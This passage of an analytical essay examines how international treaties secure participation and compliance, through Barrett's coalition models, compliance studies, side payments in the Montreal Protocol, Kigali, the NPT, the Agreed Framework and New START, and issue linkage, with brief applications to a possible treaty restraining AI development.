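So far each state has chosen only once, but in practice states choose every year and can respond to what others did the year before. The harshest response is for every state to stop restraining itself permanently once one state cheats. In the example, a state that cheated would get 57 instead of 50 for one year and then 0 instead of 50 every year afterwards, so it would not cheat if it cared enough about the future. This works for any number of states, so repetition seems to solve the problem.

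The punishment hurts the states that carry it out. Nineteen of them would have to give up 50 a year forever because one state cheated, and they would do better to forgive it and start again. Barrett therefore considers a milder strategy called "Getting-Even", in which a state that cheated for one year makes amends by restraining itself for a year while the others do not.

During the year of punishment, each of the other states gets 3 from the offender's restraint. If they forgave the offender immediately, each would get 50, so they would forgive it, and a potential cheat knows this. If there were only four states in the world, the threat to punish would be credible, because punishing would give the other three 3 each, while full cooperation would give them 2 each. With five states, full cooperation would give each of them 5, so they would forgive again.

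The limit is therefore still four. Repetition explains why members comply, which was an assumption in the one-off version, but in this example it does not allow a larger group to cooperate fully.

Barrett shows that two identical, patient states can always sustain mutual restraint if both gain from it and each can see what the other does. The argument that a treaty needs a further concession is therefore much stronger for a treaty among many states than for one between two. An agreement between the United States and China might hold on mutual restraint alone if both gain roughly equally and can detect each other's violations. Critics of the test-ban treaty doubted that violations could be detected.

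### Depth against participation

If restraint cost 58 instead of 10, with everything else in the example unchanged, c/b would be 19.33 and all 20 states would stay in the treaty. If one left, the other nineteen would each get 57 − 58 = −1 by continuing restraint, so they would stop. This makes the treaty very stable, but each member gets only 60 − 58 = 2 from it.

In Barrett's model, a treaty can keep all the world's states as members only when the total gains from cooperation are small. In his larger example, 150 states can sustain full cooperation, but each gains just 1. He concludes that states are least able to cooperate when they most need to.

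Negotiators can also try to keep members by asking less of them. This would not work in the original example, because halving the obligation would halve both b and c and leave c/b the same. But outside the model, the first cuts are often the cheapest, and some states would make them anyway. A treaty that required only those cuts could attract almost every state and change very little. About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity, and the UN's food agency, FAO, asked whether the conventions had achieved full cooperation or had merely written down what states would have done without them.

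Political scientists call this property depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Deep treaties with many members are the hardest to sustain. But most economic research on why states join environmental agreements has been theoretical, as Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) point out in *The Participation Dilemma*. The models are better at explaining why cooperation fails than at predicting how many states will join a particular treaty.

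### Do states keep the promises they make?

If members often broke their promises, even the four-member coalition would be too much to expect. In *On Compliance*, the law scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) are more hopeful, assuming that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They call this an assumption, not a finding, and doubt that anyone could measure the overall rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious how to count the borders it respected.

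They give three reasons for the assumption. Governments have limited time and staff, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. Once a treaty becomes part of a bureaucracy's routine, an official who wants to violate it has to persuade colleagues who expect to follow it. States also help write the treaties they join, so the obligations usually reflect their interests to some extent.

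Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fail to comply with a treaty, the cause is often ambiguous terms, a lack of money or skilled staff, or changed social and economic conditions, rather than a decision to cheat. In their view, sanctions are a poor remedy for such problems and are costly and difficult to organise. Help with implementation, better ways to settle disputes and more openness about what each state is doing should work better.

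Canada fits this account only partly. Economic growth made its target harder to reach, but the target was clear, Canada had the money and administrative capacity to comply, and its government deliberately chose not to.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that states may comply because they avoid treaties that would be hard to keep. They illustrate this with a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, make as few mistakes at concerts as those in a district that has made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

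They illustrate the point with two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% can survive if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of never cooperating again can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Barrett's point about renegotiation suggests this figure is too high, since both states would want to end a permanent tariff war.

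This argument shows that high compliance is weak evidence against the need for enforcement. It does not show that any particular treaty is shallow, because nobody can observe what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from conditions at signing or from earlier trends, but admit that both methods are crude. Enforcement also does not have to be written into a treaty. The political scientist Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that fear of retaliation helped sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal penalties.

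Barrett thinks both sides of this debate overlook the difference between breaking a treaty and not joining it. International law requires states to keep only the treaties they choose to join. In his one-off model, Barrett concedes perfect compliance to Chayes and Chayes, but large groups still fail to cooperate fully. He also argues that a treaty that can deter states from leaving can deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left. Kyoto, by contrast, penalised members that missed their targets but let them escape the penalty by leaving.

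### Do treaties change behaviour, or attract the willing?

If states choose treaties that suit them, members will behave better than non-members even when the treaty has no effect. Jana von Stein tested this possibility in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons had earlier found that countries accepting this obligation were more likely to leave such payments unrestricted.

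Von Stein argued that these countries already differed from the rest. The Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they accepted the obligation, so acceptance partly identified those that were ready to comply. Once she allowed for this selection, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They compared countries with similar characteristics and still found that the commitment had an effect. The disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers cannot directly observe a government's willingness to comply, and their results depend on how they adjust for it.

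If an AI safety treaty attracted only governments that already planned to restrain their developers, its compliance record would look excellent, but it would do little to reduce the danger.

### The evidence from 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The researchers looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224 relevant studies in about 24,000 records. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so they could compare, for example, a change in trade with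 a change in child labour.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The researchers found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some may even have done harm. The studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

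The review also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement here means a specific consequence set out in the treaty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. The researchers linked only enforcement to better results. According to their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, they had planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before they saw the results, so this is less likely to be a pattern they found by searching through the data.

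This correlation across treaties supports Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who trust openness more than punishment. But states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so Von Stein's problem applies to enforcement clauses as well as to membership. The lack of a significant effect also does not prove that a treaty did nothing. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit.

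K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021) reports that large statistical studies of these treaties have mostly found little or no effect, but that the studies' methods are controversial. Case studies of how activists use the treaties in their own countries tend to be more positive, though they are less systematic.

Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. Barrett's model may help explain why. It applies to benefits that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, such as a stable climate, and he says it does not suit trade agreements. A country can keep its tariffs high against a state that refuses to lower its own, so members can deny a free-rider the treaty's benefits without a formal penalty.

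Studies that measured effects at signing found larger ones than studies that measured them later. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. He and Poirier think that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. It is also possible that governments sign when they have already decided to change, in which case signing does not cause the change. Either way, the review gives little reason to think that ratification by itself produces much restraint.

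Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better. Poirier told Nautilus that the advantage appeared in groups of fewer than about five countries, and suggested that these countries may already be like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. This resembles Barrett's prediction that small groups cooperate more easily, though the pattern is only suggestive, according to the review. The review excluded two-country treaties, so it cannot show whether a US–China agreement on AI would need formal penalties to work.

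## Side payments

A government that would lose by ratifying a treaty may still ratify it if the countries that gain pay it enough. Suppose country A gains 10 from an agreement and country B loses 4. B will refuse to ratify without a payment. If A pays B 6, A still gains 4 and B gains 2, so both can accept. Any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, and they will bargain over the amount. If B's loss were 12, no payment would work, because A would have to pay more than it gained. Side payments can therefore secure ratification only when an agreement's total gains exceed its total losses.

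Such payments are harder to arrange partly because B knows its own loss and A does not. Suppose A thinks B's loss is equally likely to be 4 or 9. B will claim it is 9 either way. If A offers slightly more than 9, B will accept and A keeps almost 1. If A offers slightly more than 4, B accepts only if its loss is 4, so A keeps almost 6 half the time, or about 3 on average. A therefore does better with the low offer, but half the time B rejects it and the agreement fails, even though a larger payment would have left both countries better off. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* analyses this problem for treaties in which developed countries pay poorer ones. A can reduce the problem by paying only for costs that B can document, but this requires someone to check the documents.

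When several countries must be paid to join, each has a reason to join last. Suppose A gains 30, but only if B, C and D all join, and each of them would lose 4 by joining. A signs up B and C and pays them 5 each. D can now demand almost 30, because A cannot recover the 10 it has paid, whatever D decides. If A had promised to pay B and C only once everyone had joined, D could still demand almost 20. A single payment formula for all three would prevent this, but only if D believes that A would abandon the agreement rather than change the formula.

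The timing of payment matters too. If A pays first, B can take the money and carry on as before, while A can refuse to pay if B restrains itself first. They can reduce this risk by splitting the exchange into small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step and both want the next instalment. This is difficult when one side's contribution comes in a single piece, such as a power station.

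### When payments bring in more members

In Barrett's basic model, each of 20 identical states could restrain itself at a cost of 10, each state's restraint was worth 3 to every state, and only four joined. Paying a fifth to join would not produce a stable agreement, even though its restraint would be worth 12 in total to the four and joining would cost it only 7. The five members would have just 25 to share, while any one of them could get 12 by leaving. Keeping all five would therefore take 60, so at least one would leave however they divided the 25.

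In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett shows that payments can achieve much more when states differ strongly. Suppose that restraint costs a state 10, and that only four of the 20 states benefit from it, each gaining 3 for every state that restrains itself. Without payments, the four restrain themselves and get 2 each. Restraint by one of the other sixteen would be worth 12 to the four together, so they can buy it for 11. If they buy restraint from all sixteen, each of the four pays 44 and gains another 48, which raises its total from 2 to 6. Each of the sixteen makes a profit of 1, and all 20 states restrain themselves.

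None of the four payers gains by leaving. If one left, restraint would be worth only 9 to the remaining three, less than it costs, so they would stop paying and stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 6. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008) that strong differences between countries effectively commit some of them to staying out of any agreement that lacks payments. If the states were identical, each would rather receive payments than make them, but here none of the four payers could pass as a country that does not care.

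Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge modeled countries that choose how far to cut their emissions, whereas Barrett had allowed only a choice between cutting and not cutting. They found that when countries differ only in how much pollution harms them, payments increase cooperation more as the gap widens, and one or two badly affected countries make the payments. Payments increase cooperation very little if countries differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, because the low-cost countries' incentive to leave grows faster than the high-cost countries' ability to pay.

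Both results come from simplified models with two types of country. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also report an earlier model, by Hoel and Schneider, in which the prospect of a payment made countries less likely to join. They report simulations, too, whose results depended heavily on the rule for dividing the money. In *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*, Dong surveyed the literature and found that payments often help when countries differ but hardly help when they are alike. Dong also found that no general theoretical conclusion was yet possible.

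### Payments inside a country

A foreign government's payment may never reach the people who can block the treaty. Suppose an agreement between countries A and B is worth 14 to A's exporters and costs A's steelmakers 4. A gains 10 overall, but the steelmakers have enough support in the legislature to stop the agreement. A's government can tax the exporters and give the steelmakers 5. This is an internal side payment, and B contributes nothing to it.

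Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, argues that the hardest bargaining is often within countries. If a government can link issues at home, factions can compensate one another, and Mayer shows that this can greatly change the international bargain. A president who can compensate domestic opponents can accept more agreements, but probably loses some bargaining power, because it becomes harder to tell foreign governments that the Senate will never accept their terms.

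Payment is only one way to overcome domestic opposition. Friman (1993), in *Side-payments versus security cards*, criticizes scholars for stressing side payments and neglecting the other tactics policymakers use when officials or interest groups block ratification. One such tactic, the "security card", is an appeal to national security, which is cheaper than a subsidy but persuades only people who believe the security claim.

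Domestic side payments could also help where foreign concessions are useless, as they probably were for the disabilities convention. The convention fell only five votes short in the Senate, and the White House might have changed a few votes by offering senators favours on unrelated matters.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required a phase-out.

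The United States needed no payment to join the Montreal Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reproduces estimates the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Montreal Protocol in force | United States makes the same cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
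| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that the disease would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. On these figures the United States would have gained by cutting alone, so it had no incentive to free-ride. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, at little cost. American companies had also begun to see a market for substitutes. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had dismissed the science in the 1970s but supported an international freeze in 1986. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

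Estimates that run to 2165 are easy to attack. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was reliable. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued about a decade after the treaty that the threat had been exaggerated and the costs were substantial. But if the EPA's cost figure was roughly right, the agency could have overstated the benefits fiftyfold and they would still have exceeded the costs in both columns. Sunstein adds that new technology made the cuts cheaper than expected. In any case, his argument depends on what American officials believed, and they had no systematic analysis at the time showing that the treaty was a bad deal.

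Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to use many more as they grew richer. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. Many developing countries also had less to gain from the treaty, because skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. Rich countries still needed their cooperation. American forecasts for 2100 put ozone loss at 50% without controls, 49% if the United States acted alone and 1.2% with the treaty. Barrett expects side payments to work in this situation, where a few states care far more about the harm than the rest but cannot prevent it by themselves.

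The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Sunstein gives $400 million as the initial sum, but the Fund's first budget, for 1991–1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund pays only the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. A committee with equal numbers of donors and recipients decides what these are, so a country that exaggerates its losses has to convince the donors.

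The protocol also bans members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which reduces the payment needed to persuade a country to join. If B would lose 4 by joining and 3 by being excluded from the trade, a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. The same developing countries faced the trade ban and received the money, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. China and India held out for money, which suggests that the ban alone was not enough for them.

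Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Not all of this was due to the treaty. Sunstein notes that many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than it required, although some may have done so because they expected the obligation.

Donors renew the Multilateral Fund every three years, so recipients bear the risk that the money will shrink while their obligations continue. They received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reported in July 2026 that the treaty's expert panel estimated needs of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report on the treaty, the parties agreed in November on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest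 was carried over. The total is little more than half the panel's lower estimate. The large carry-over suggests that the Fund had been spending money more slowly than donors supplied it, so the shortfall may do less harm than it seems. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026) describes the Fund as enabling developing countries to carry out the agreed cuts, and a serious shortage would give them an excuse to miss their targets.

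### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that many companies had adopted as ozone-safe replacements for CFCs. Most industrialised countries had to cut HFC use by 10% by 2019 and must cut it by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use by 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045, while a small group could wait until 2028 to freeze. Donors offered $80 million for early action, but only to developing countries that chose the 2024 date, according to a statement carried by Imperial Valley News in October 2016. The donors were therefore paying for a faster schedule as well as for membership.

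The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, five more than it needed. Foreign governments paid the United States nothing in return. Much of American industry wanted the amendment, including the main trade association for makers of air conditioners and refrigerators. American chemical companies had invested in substitutes for HFCs and hoped to sell them abroad. The amendment also bans trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, so staying out would have threatened their exports. A 2020 law already required American companies to phase down HFCs on almost the same schedule, so ratification added little to their costs.

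Senators disliked China's status as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and voted 96 to 0 for a declaration that it should lose that status. They then approved the Kigali Amendment anyway, although it gave China the later schedule. In 1997 the Senate had objected to Kyoto partly because China faced no limits in the same period. Kigali gave China a dated obligation, and American companies expected to make money. Unequal terms are apparently much easier to accept when the cost is low.

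### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is often described as a grand bargain. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they received a promise of access to civil nuclear technology, and the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. On this reading, access to civil nuclear technology is a side payment and disarmament is delayed mutual restraint.

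The nuclear powers were slow to act on their commitment to disarm under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stock of warheads grew by more than half between 1968 and the mid-1980s, yet states kept joining the treaty, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. If disarmament had been an essential part of the bargain, more states should have left.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue instead that the regime worked because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to enforce it. Both superpowers stood to lose influence if nuclear weapons spread, so they cooperated to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting them. The United States, for example, pressed South Korea to abandon its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, which it did in 1976. This case only partly supports their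 explanation, because part of the American threat was to withhold help with civil nuclear power, which works only on a country that values the help.

Many members may also have joined because a state without nuclear weapons gains if its neighbours stay without them too. States with this motive would need neither payments nor threats to join. The three explanations probably fit different countries, so the treaty is weak evidence that side payments are necessary.

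The civil help may even have worked against the treaty's purpose. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it after use. The assistance may not have caused the weapons programmes, since a government that already wanted a bomb would have had good reason to request it. Even so, a payment in technology that a state can use to break the treaty is riskier than a payment in money. Sharing advanced AI in return for restraint could raise the same problem.

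### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to something closer to a direct trade. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, including one working reactor and two larger ones under construction, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, which were less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

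The negotiators tried to solve the timing problem by dividing the deal into steps. The oil came in instalments, in exchange for a freeze that North Korea could reverse. North Korea would have to account fully for its past nuclear activities before it received the key parts of the new reactors, and would dismantle its old facilities only as the new ones were finished. But the reactors were too large to divide into many small exchanges, so for years each side had to trust that the other would eventually deliver the most valuable part of what it had promised.

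The Agreed Framework was a political commitment, so the Senate never voted on it, but Congress still controlled American funding. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won both houses a few weeks after it was signed. Oil shipments often arrived late. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, but builders did not pour the first foundation until August 2002.

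In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

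Each side could blame the other. The promised reactors were years behind schedule before the accusation, but North Korea had probably begun work on enrichment by then. The payments bought a pause in plutonium production that lasted about as long as the payments did. North Korea produced no new plutonium at its known facilities for eight years, and its two larger reactors never operated. But about 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in the country under seal, so when the deal collapsed, North Korea could use them within months.

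### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Russia gave the United States no side payment, but some Republican senators wanted more spending on America's own nuclear weapons in exchange for their support. Senator Jon Kyl led the bargaining. President Barack Obama's administration proposed spending more than $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. The Senate had asked for similar reassurance before it approved the 1963 test ban.

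The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, including at least seven from Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Thirteen Republicans voted for it. Kyl was not among them, though the spending he had demanded probably helped persuade some of his colleagues. It is hard to know how many, because the administration had planned some of the spending anyway and military leaders who supported the treaty had also advised several Republicans.

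A senator who votes for a treaty in return for ten years of spending has to vote before the money is provided, with no guarantee that it will be. The Senate anticipated this problem in its resolution on New START. If Congress failed to provide the planned money, the President had to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Congress capped federal spending in 2011, and the administration's budget request for 2013 fell below the plan. Republicans complained that Obama had broken his promise, but the treaty was already in force and they could not take back their votes.

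## Issue linkage

Issue linkage brings a second subject into the bargaining, which helps when neither legislature would vote to send money to a rival. By contrast, the senators who wanted spending on nuclear laboratories in return for approving New START were bargaining within a single subject.

Suppose country A wants to inspect country B's weapons factories, and B wants A to lower its tariffs and grant B fishing rights in its waters.

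| | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, inspections | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Issue 2, tariffs | −3 | +4 | A refuses |
| Issues 1 and 2 together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Issue 3, fishing | −3 | +2 | A refuses |
| All three together | −1 | +4 | A refuses |

Inspections and tariffs each fail alone, but linking them leaves both countries better off by 2. Each country gives up something it values less than the other does. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain such bargains. They noted that most well-known linkages proposed at the time came from governments trying to use their strength on one issue to win concessions on another. Their theory added mutual gain as another reason to link issues.

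*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding a subject to a negotiation can create a range of possible agreements or destroy one. Suppose countries A and B are negotiating an agreement, and B would do better if it also covered fishing. B may insist on including fishing, but A would then lose overall and reject the whole package. B ought to drop the demand, but it may be unable to if its fishing industry can block ratification, or if "B" is really a group of countries and some of them care only about fish. Larger bargains also cost more to negotiate, a point that *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) finds in both Sebenius's paper and another early work.

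### Threats and enforcement

A could instead threaten to raise its tariffs unless B accepts inspections. B would then accept if the tariffs would leave it worse off by more than 2. Carrying out the threat would hurt A too, but A has to do so only if B refuses, whereas A has to deliver on a promise if B accepts. Threats are therefore easy to make, but B has good reason to doubt and resent them. If B gives in, it ends up worse off than before the talks, so it has a reason to depend less on A in future. Any American threat to slow China's AI development unless China accepted restraint would face the same problem.

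Linkage can also help keep states in an agreement after they have joined. In Barrett's example, each of the 20 states got 50 from full cooperation but could get 57 by leaving. If members also shared something worth 8 to each of them, such as access to one another's markets, and denied it to outsiders, a member would get 58 by staying and 57 by leaving, so nobody would leave. This works only if members are able and willing to withhold the benefit from outsiders.

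Linking punishments can be risky, but it can also keep a state from breaking an agreement it would otherwise break. Suppose a state would gain 6 by cheating on an arms limit and lose 4 later, when other states stopped observing it. Cheating on a trade agreement would gain it 2 and lose it 7. If the punishments are separate, it would cheat on the arms limit and keep the trade agreement. If its partners will end both agreements when it breaks either, cheating on both would gain it 8 and lose it 11, so it would keep both.

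If a country would lose only 3 from the end of the trade agreement, it would gain 8 and lose 7 by cheating on both agreements. It would then break both, although it would have kept the trade agreement if the two had not been linked. One agreement can therefore support another only if the parties value the first enough.

### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

It is hard to test whether linkage helps states reach agreement, because failed talks often leave very little record. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined a database of military alliances with data on failed alliance negotiations that he gathered from published diplomatic histories. The data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. Only 20 negotiations included an offer of trade or aid. In 1816, for example, Britain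 offered to help Spain against rebellions in its colonies only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast matched negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. He estimated that an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks, which would inflate this estimate. When he allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points.

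Before 1860, trade offers seemed to reduce the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Many governments then suspected that free trade mainly served British interests, so an offer of it may have been worth little to them. Both estimates rest on only 12 trade offers across the whole study period. Matching also cannot remove every difference between negotiations. If diplomats offered trade mainly when they already expected to succeed, the offers would look more effective than they were.

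The dissertation also tested whether linkage made alliances more reliable by looking at buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and are easy to invade. Those in alliances with trade provisions were invaded less often, and their allies broke the terms opportunistically less often. This fits the theory, though allies may have added trade provisions mainly to alliances they already meant to keep, as Downs and colleagues would suspect.

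Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied the power of farmers to block trade deals, using American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. In talks about farming alone, farmers fought any concession and few other groups cared. If the deal also covered industry, exporters had a reason to lobby for concessions on farming.

Exporters will lobby only if they believe the two subjects will succeed or fail together. In the Tokyo Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments could choose among ten separate agreements, but the Uruguay Round of 1986–1994 was a single package. In 1990 Latin American countries walked out of a meeting in Brussels, saying they would agree to nothing without a substantial deal on farming. When the head of the trade organisation put everything into one draft the following year, Japan's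 exporters endorsed all of it and urged their government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan ended its ban on rice imports in 1993.

*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) estimated the effect of issue linkage from 267 cases, each covering one product in one negotiation. Compared with talks on farming alone, a strong link to other sectors raised the probability of major liberalisation by about 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the EU. The most severe American trade threats raised it by 38 points in Japan and had no clear effect in the EU.

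Even in Japan, threats worked much better when the ruling party was secure. With a specific threat, the estimated probability of major liberalisation was 15% if the party held 40% of lower-house seats and 74% if it held 60%. The effect of linkage did not depend on the party's strength in this way. Apparently, a weak government can more easily accept a promise that brings exporters onto its side than a threat that makes it look bullied.

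Davis gave her highest score for linkage to the Uruguay Round and to certain legal disputes, so her estimates may partly reflect other unusual features of that round. In *Agricultural Trade*, a review of her book on the subject, Schoppa objects that states bargain hard over which subjects to link, so a strong link may reflect the power of the states that wanted it. During the Tokyo Round, Europe succeeded in keeping farm trade separate from the industrial tariffs it wanted to cut. In the Uruguay Round, the United States insisted on a tighter link, with support from other farm exporters. Schoppa also points out that Japan replaced its rice ban with a tariff of about 450%, which shows how little a legislature may have to give up when it accepts a linked deal.

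### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The treaty needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so the other countries could reach only about 47%. Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and each existing member had the right to demand its own agreement with Russia first.

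On 21 May 2004 the European Union signed its agreement on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin then promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. The Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* reported that he denied the two issues were linked but said the EU's compromise "cannot but affect positively our position" on Kyoto. Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) reported that the EU did not get what it wanted on energy in the same talks. The Kyoto pledge may therefore have mattered more to the EU.

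Putin also said he could not guarantee ratification because the decision was up to parliament, according to Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004). But the government submitted the treaty on 7 October, and both chambers approved it that month. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) took this speed as a sign of how effectively Putin's political machine worked. The EU therefore needed to persuade only Putin, which is much easier than winning the votes of 67 US senators.

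Accounts differ on how far the WTO deal caused Russia to ratify Kyoto. Firsova and Taplin (2024), in *A Review of Kyoto Protocol Adoption in Russia*, conclude that Russia hesitated mainly because it was bargaining with the EU, and that domestic economic motives mattered much less. Russia's economics ministry wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip for WTO entry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, had warned that the treaty would condemn Russia to poverty. The legal scholar Douma, citing the European commissioner Günter Verheugen, thinks this hostility was probably a tactic to win concessions. But Verheugen represented the EU in the bargain, and Illarionov kept attacking the treaty after the EU made its offer, so Illarionov's opposition, at least, was probably sincere.

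Other accounts give more weight to politics inside Russia. Buchner and Dall'Olio (2005) traced the role of domestic groups and confirmed that the president's role was central. *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?* finds that several domestic and foreign pressures shaped the decision. These accounts are compatible with a bargain, since a president who decides almost alone can also trade ratification for concessions.

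Russia may have had reason to ratify anyway. Its emissions had fallen sharply after Soviet industry collapsed and were well below its Kyoto limit, so it could expect to sell emission credits, as fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* reported. The American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer, but the treaty still required almost nothing of Russia. The EU may therefore have made concessions for a ratification that would eventually have happened without them, because it could not tell whether Russia's reluctance was real. The timing of the WTO agreement and Putin's words suggest that the agreement at least brought ratification forward.

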